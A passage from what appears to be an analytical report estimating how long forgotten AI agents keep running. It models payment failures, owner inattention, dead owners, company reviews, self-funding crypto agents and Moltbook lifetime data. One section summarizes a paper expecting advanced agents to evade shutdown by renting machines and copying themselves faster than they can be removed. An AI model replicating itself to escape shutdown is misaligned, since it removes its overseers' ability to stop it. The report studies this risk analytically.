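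A failed charge can draw the owner's attention back to the account. Einav and colleagues cite a Danish competition authority study that found subscribers whose payments are rejected are 70% more likely to cancel. An owner who reads the host's email might instead enter a new card, which could keep the agent running for years longer.

### An updated card and a forgetful owner

If card updates always reach both companies, the payments end only if the forgetful owner notices and cancels them. In that case no charge fails, so there is no grace period to add to the estimate.

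| | λ = 0.18 | λ = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of owners have made a decision after | About 4 months | About 15 months |
| Only a tenth have made no decision after | About 12 months | About 50 months |

At the higher rate, about 9% of forgotten agents run unnoticed for a year and under 1% for two. At the lower rate, 58% last a year and 33% last two. The true rate for a small cloud bill could easily lie outside this range.

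Average survival falls only modestly if merchants don't get the new details when a card is replaced. Suppose the bank replaces the card after 36 months. At λ = 0.18, almost no forgotten agents are still running by then, so the average barely changes. At λ = 0.045, about 19% are still running, and losing them lowers the average survival from 22 months to 18.

The estimates of several years also assume that the agent keeps working, but a retired model or broken software could stop it sooner. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes how connected devices failed as certificates expired and backend services changed, and how AI models are replaced far faster than the systems around them.

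### A dead owner with money in the bank

Suppose the owner dies in early January 2027 and nobody tells the bank. The checking account holds $20,000 and automatically pays $1,000 of bills a month, including the card bill with the agent's charges. The money lasts 20 months, to the end of August 2028. The next card bill goes unpaid, and the issuer may block the card at once or let charges through for up to about six months. The host's grace period then adds more time.

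The agent accounts for only about $45 of the $1,000, so its price hardly affects the result. If the household bills were $500 instead, the agent would run for 40 months before the first missed payment.

Pia Farrenkopf's bank account kept paying her bills for about four years after her death, but banks presumably learn of most deaths much sooner. Her case took several coincidences. VOA reports that she had no family nearby, a neighbor trimmed her lawn, and her mail went to the post office. According to AP, her relatives were used to going years without hearing from her. An owner with a job and a family would be missed within days, and the agent might then stop within a month or two.

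State unclaimed-property law can also end the payments while the account still has money. But *The Power of Positive Legislation*, a presentation by NAUPA, the association of state unclaimed-property officials, explains that automatic transactions count as a sign of the owner's continued interest under the revised uniform act, which 13 states have adopted in some form. NAUPA wants states to change this, partly because the owner may be dead.

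Idaho, like Illinois, excludes only recurring ACH transfers. Florida excludes any automatic withdrawal the owner authorized earlier, which seems to cover a host's debit card charge too.

At the same $1,000 a month in bills, $54,000 would last 54 months in a state that counts automatic payments as account activity. In a state that ignores them and has a three-year dormancy period, the bank might have to hand over the remaining $18,000 or so after about 36 months. NAUPA says Illinois and Vermont have shorter dormancy periods for owners who have died.

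The card has to last that long as well, and nobody is there to activate a replacement.

### A company that keeps paying

Suppose the employee who set up an agent leaves, and the company keeps paying for it with a shared card. Someone reviews the recurring charges every quarter, each review has a 10% chance of catching this one, and the card expires after 30 months and nobody updates it. On average, payments then continue for about six and a half reviews, or nearly 20 months. The agent has a 35% chance of still running when the card expires.

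The result depends almost entirely on the 10% chance that a review catches the charge, and that figure is invented. If the chance were 50%, the agent would run for six months on average. If the reviews never caught the charge, the agent would run until the card expired, and if the company paid by invoice, there would be no card expiry to stop it. The one-month end of the range applies when the card is in the employee's own name and the company cancels it at once.

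Some evidence suggests that companies lose track of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for shutting agents down.

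Token Security, the company that paid for the survey, sells tools for finding and managing such agents and helped write the questionnaire. The 82% is also ambiguous evidence about survival, because it shows that unknown agents are common, but all of them had just been found. The survey had no question about how long they had been running, which is the number needed for this estimate. The 21% is more useful, because without a formal process, whether an agent keeps running depends on whether a colleague remembers it.

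### Grace period or continued payment

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters. In the baseline case, the card expires after 14 months, λ = 0.045, and the grace period is 14 days. The agent then runs for 10.8 months on average, including cases where the owner notices early.

| Input changed | New value | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 10.8 months |
| Grace period | 1 day | 10.6 months |
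| Grace period | 60 days | 11.0 months |
| Attention rate | 0.18 | 5.2 months |
| Attention rate | 0.502 | 2.0 months |
| Card's remaining life | 2 months | 2.4 months |
| Card's remaining life | No limit, because updates work | 22.2 months |
| Model credit | $60 without auto-reload | 2.0 months |

Stretching the grace period from one day to 60 adds less than two weeks to the average survival time. Nearly half of the owners cancel before the card fails, so they never use the grace period. For the others, the model credit runs out after 10 to 40 days, however long the host waits. Even if a different, working card paid for the model account, a 60-day grace period would raise the average only to 11.6 months.

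Continued payment affects survival time far more than grace periods do, so the unpublished grace periods at Amazon, Microsoft and Google weaken the estimate less than they first appear to. Someone who wanted a better estimate could first check whether auto-reload is on, which takes a minute, then find out whether the merchants get new card details, and then how often the owner looks at the card statement.

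The ranking reverses when payments stop soon after the owner's attention lapses. If an insolvent owner's card fails after one month, a 40-day grace period more than doubles the agent's life. If somebody cancels a card to stop a misbehaving agent, the agent keeps running until the next charge fails and the grace period ends. Under these assumptions that could take about six weeks, so cancelling the card is a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency.

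### Agents that pay their own bills

Some agents hold their own money, usually in a cryptocurrency wallet that the program controls. Such an agent doesn't depend on a working card or on an owner who overlooks the charges, so C drops out of the formula, and N matters only if somebody still has the power to switch the agent off. What remains is M. If B is the balance, c the agent's daily costs and e its daily earnings, the money lasts

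M = B / (c − e)

days, as long as e is smaller than c. If the agent earns at least as much as it spends, the money may never run out, though a bad month could still empty a small wallet.

An agent with no earnings lasts for its prepaid balance divided by its daily spending. Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we’re two* describes programming agents that share one wallet and stop when it is empty. The budget was €1.50 a day for four agents and €1 a day for the two that remained. On 2 May 2026 the wallet held 113.89 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The page gives the remaining time as roughly 113 days, but this divides dollars by euros without converting them. At an illustrative rate of $1.15 to the euro, the balance would last 99 days.

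*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is a much better test of whether agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. The researchers set up six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw and gave them memory, internet access and a starting balance of $600. None earned enough before the money ran out, so from 9 May 2026 the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of one agent's essays, enough to cover eight hours at $15 a day.

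The researchers blame both the agents and the websites they used. The agents were good at solving problems they were given but much weaker at finding work that would pay their costs. The websites hindered them with phone verification and other checks meant for humans.

The agents' schedule greatly affected their costs. At first the program woke an agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that controls its own schedule can make its money last longer by doing less, but the owner of a forgotten agent can't count on it doing so.

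These agents weren't really unattended, since people created their accounts and repaired their failures. They also ran on models from early 2026 or before, and agents' ability to earn money is changing quickly. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, as a reason to doubt that agents can support themselves. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. An agent would also have to find clients and get paid, but the same experiment with newer models might well end differently.

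Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. They point out that such an agent still depends on a particular host, or on an account that required somebody's identity, and that whoever shuts down that host or account stops the agent regardless of its balance. In the formula, M may be unlimited for every bill while S is still short for one account.

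They expect more advanced agents to get around this by renting other machines and copying themselves faster than anyone can take the copies down. Each copy would still last only as long as its shortest-lived account, but the group would last as long as its longest-lived copy. The gain depends on whether the copies can fail separately. If four copies share one wallet and none earns anything, they empty it four times as fast and all stop on the same day.

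*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment that started in December 2024, in which each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reaches a value of $500,000 may create offspring, and one that doesn't get there within a set period, such as 14 days, has to delete itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

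That wallet would pay the example agent's bills for more than 200 years, so money no longer limited the survivor. The deaths of the others are weak evidence about unpaid bills, because the experiment was designed to kill unsuccessful agents. Automated traders also wiped out one early generation by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, go further and argue that an agent on a blockchain can't die. It freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes when anyone adds money, even decades later. The owner's death changes nothing, because the wallet's keys don't expire and the blockchain has no record of who is alive. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and doesn't measure how long agents survive.

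In this report's terms, Hu and Fangting describe a suspension that is never followed by closure or deletion. That seems plausible for the part of an agent stored on a blockchain, as long as people keep the blockchain running. It is more doubtful for the rest. An agent that keeps its notes with an ordinary storage company could lose them within months of the last payment, and the model it was built around may no longer exist when new money arrives. Hu and Fangting also mention that companies that issue digital currencies can freeze an agent's funds and that other services can refuse to deal with it, so the agent may be unable to use the money it has.

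### What is known about real lifetimes

A useful record of agent lifetimes would include the date each owner stopped checking on the agent, the date the agent stopped running, and the cause. No public data set from 2026 has all three, and the large ones count registrations or posts.

Registrations are the least informative evidence of how long agents survive. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a public registry that had more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains by May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file that listed an address where the agent could be reached. Most of the others were probably placeholders that never ran, so counting them as dead agents would be wrong.

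Posts are somewhat better evidence, because an agent has to be running to write one. Several groups have studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last action of 15,082 early accounts. The median was two and a half minutes. About 24% lasted a day, and 13% lasted three days.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted only agents that had taken at least five actions. Of these 53,809 agents, 92.7% had gone silent by the end of a 40-day period. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covered a longer period and found that the number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch and had fallen to less than a tenth of that by October.

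These figures measure how long an agent keeps using one website, so they don't show that the estimates in the table of five cases are far too long. An agent stops posting on Moltbook if its owner removes the site from its list of tasks, but it can keep running. Many of these agents also run on their owners' own computers, so they have no hosting payment that could fail.

The methods also shorten the measured lifetimes. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted an agent as stopped if it had done nothing for just over two days, so they could easily have counted one that posted weekly as stopped. In the study of early accounts, the average lifespan fell from 85 hours for the first arrivals to 0.7 hours for the last, but at least part of that fall must be because late arrivals could be observed for less time.

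Agents' lifetimes are not independent. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. When one of those people loses interest, dozens of agents may go silent on the same day. Hosted agents that share an owner and a payment card could also stop together, so a survey of a thousand agents could contain far fewer than a thousand separate lapses in owners' attention.

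The closest thing to a record of why agents stopped is build or die's *The Graveyard*, a small list of 66 agents that ran on a prepaid deposit and had stopped by May 2026. It gives the date each agent stopped and the number of times it woke up, but not the date it started. Of the 20 entries on the opening page, 11 state a cause. Six agents ran out of money after 152 to 950 wake-ups. Users switched off the other five, four of them within 40 wake-ups.

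People who try an experimental service are probably watching their agents closely, so five out of 11 may be far above the share for forgotten servers. The figure still suggests that an agent is most likely to be shut down in its first few days, while its owner is still checking on it, and a constant attention rate doesn't account for this. If owners shut down most unwanted agents early, the agents that last beyond the first month belong mainly to people who rarely check, and the 0.045 column would fit them better than the average.
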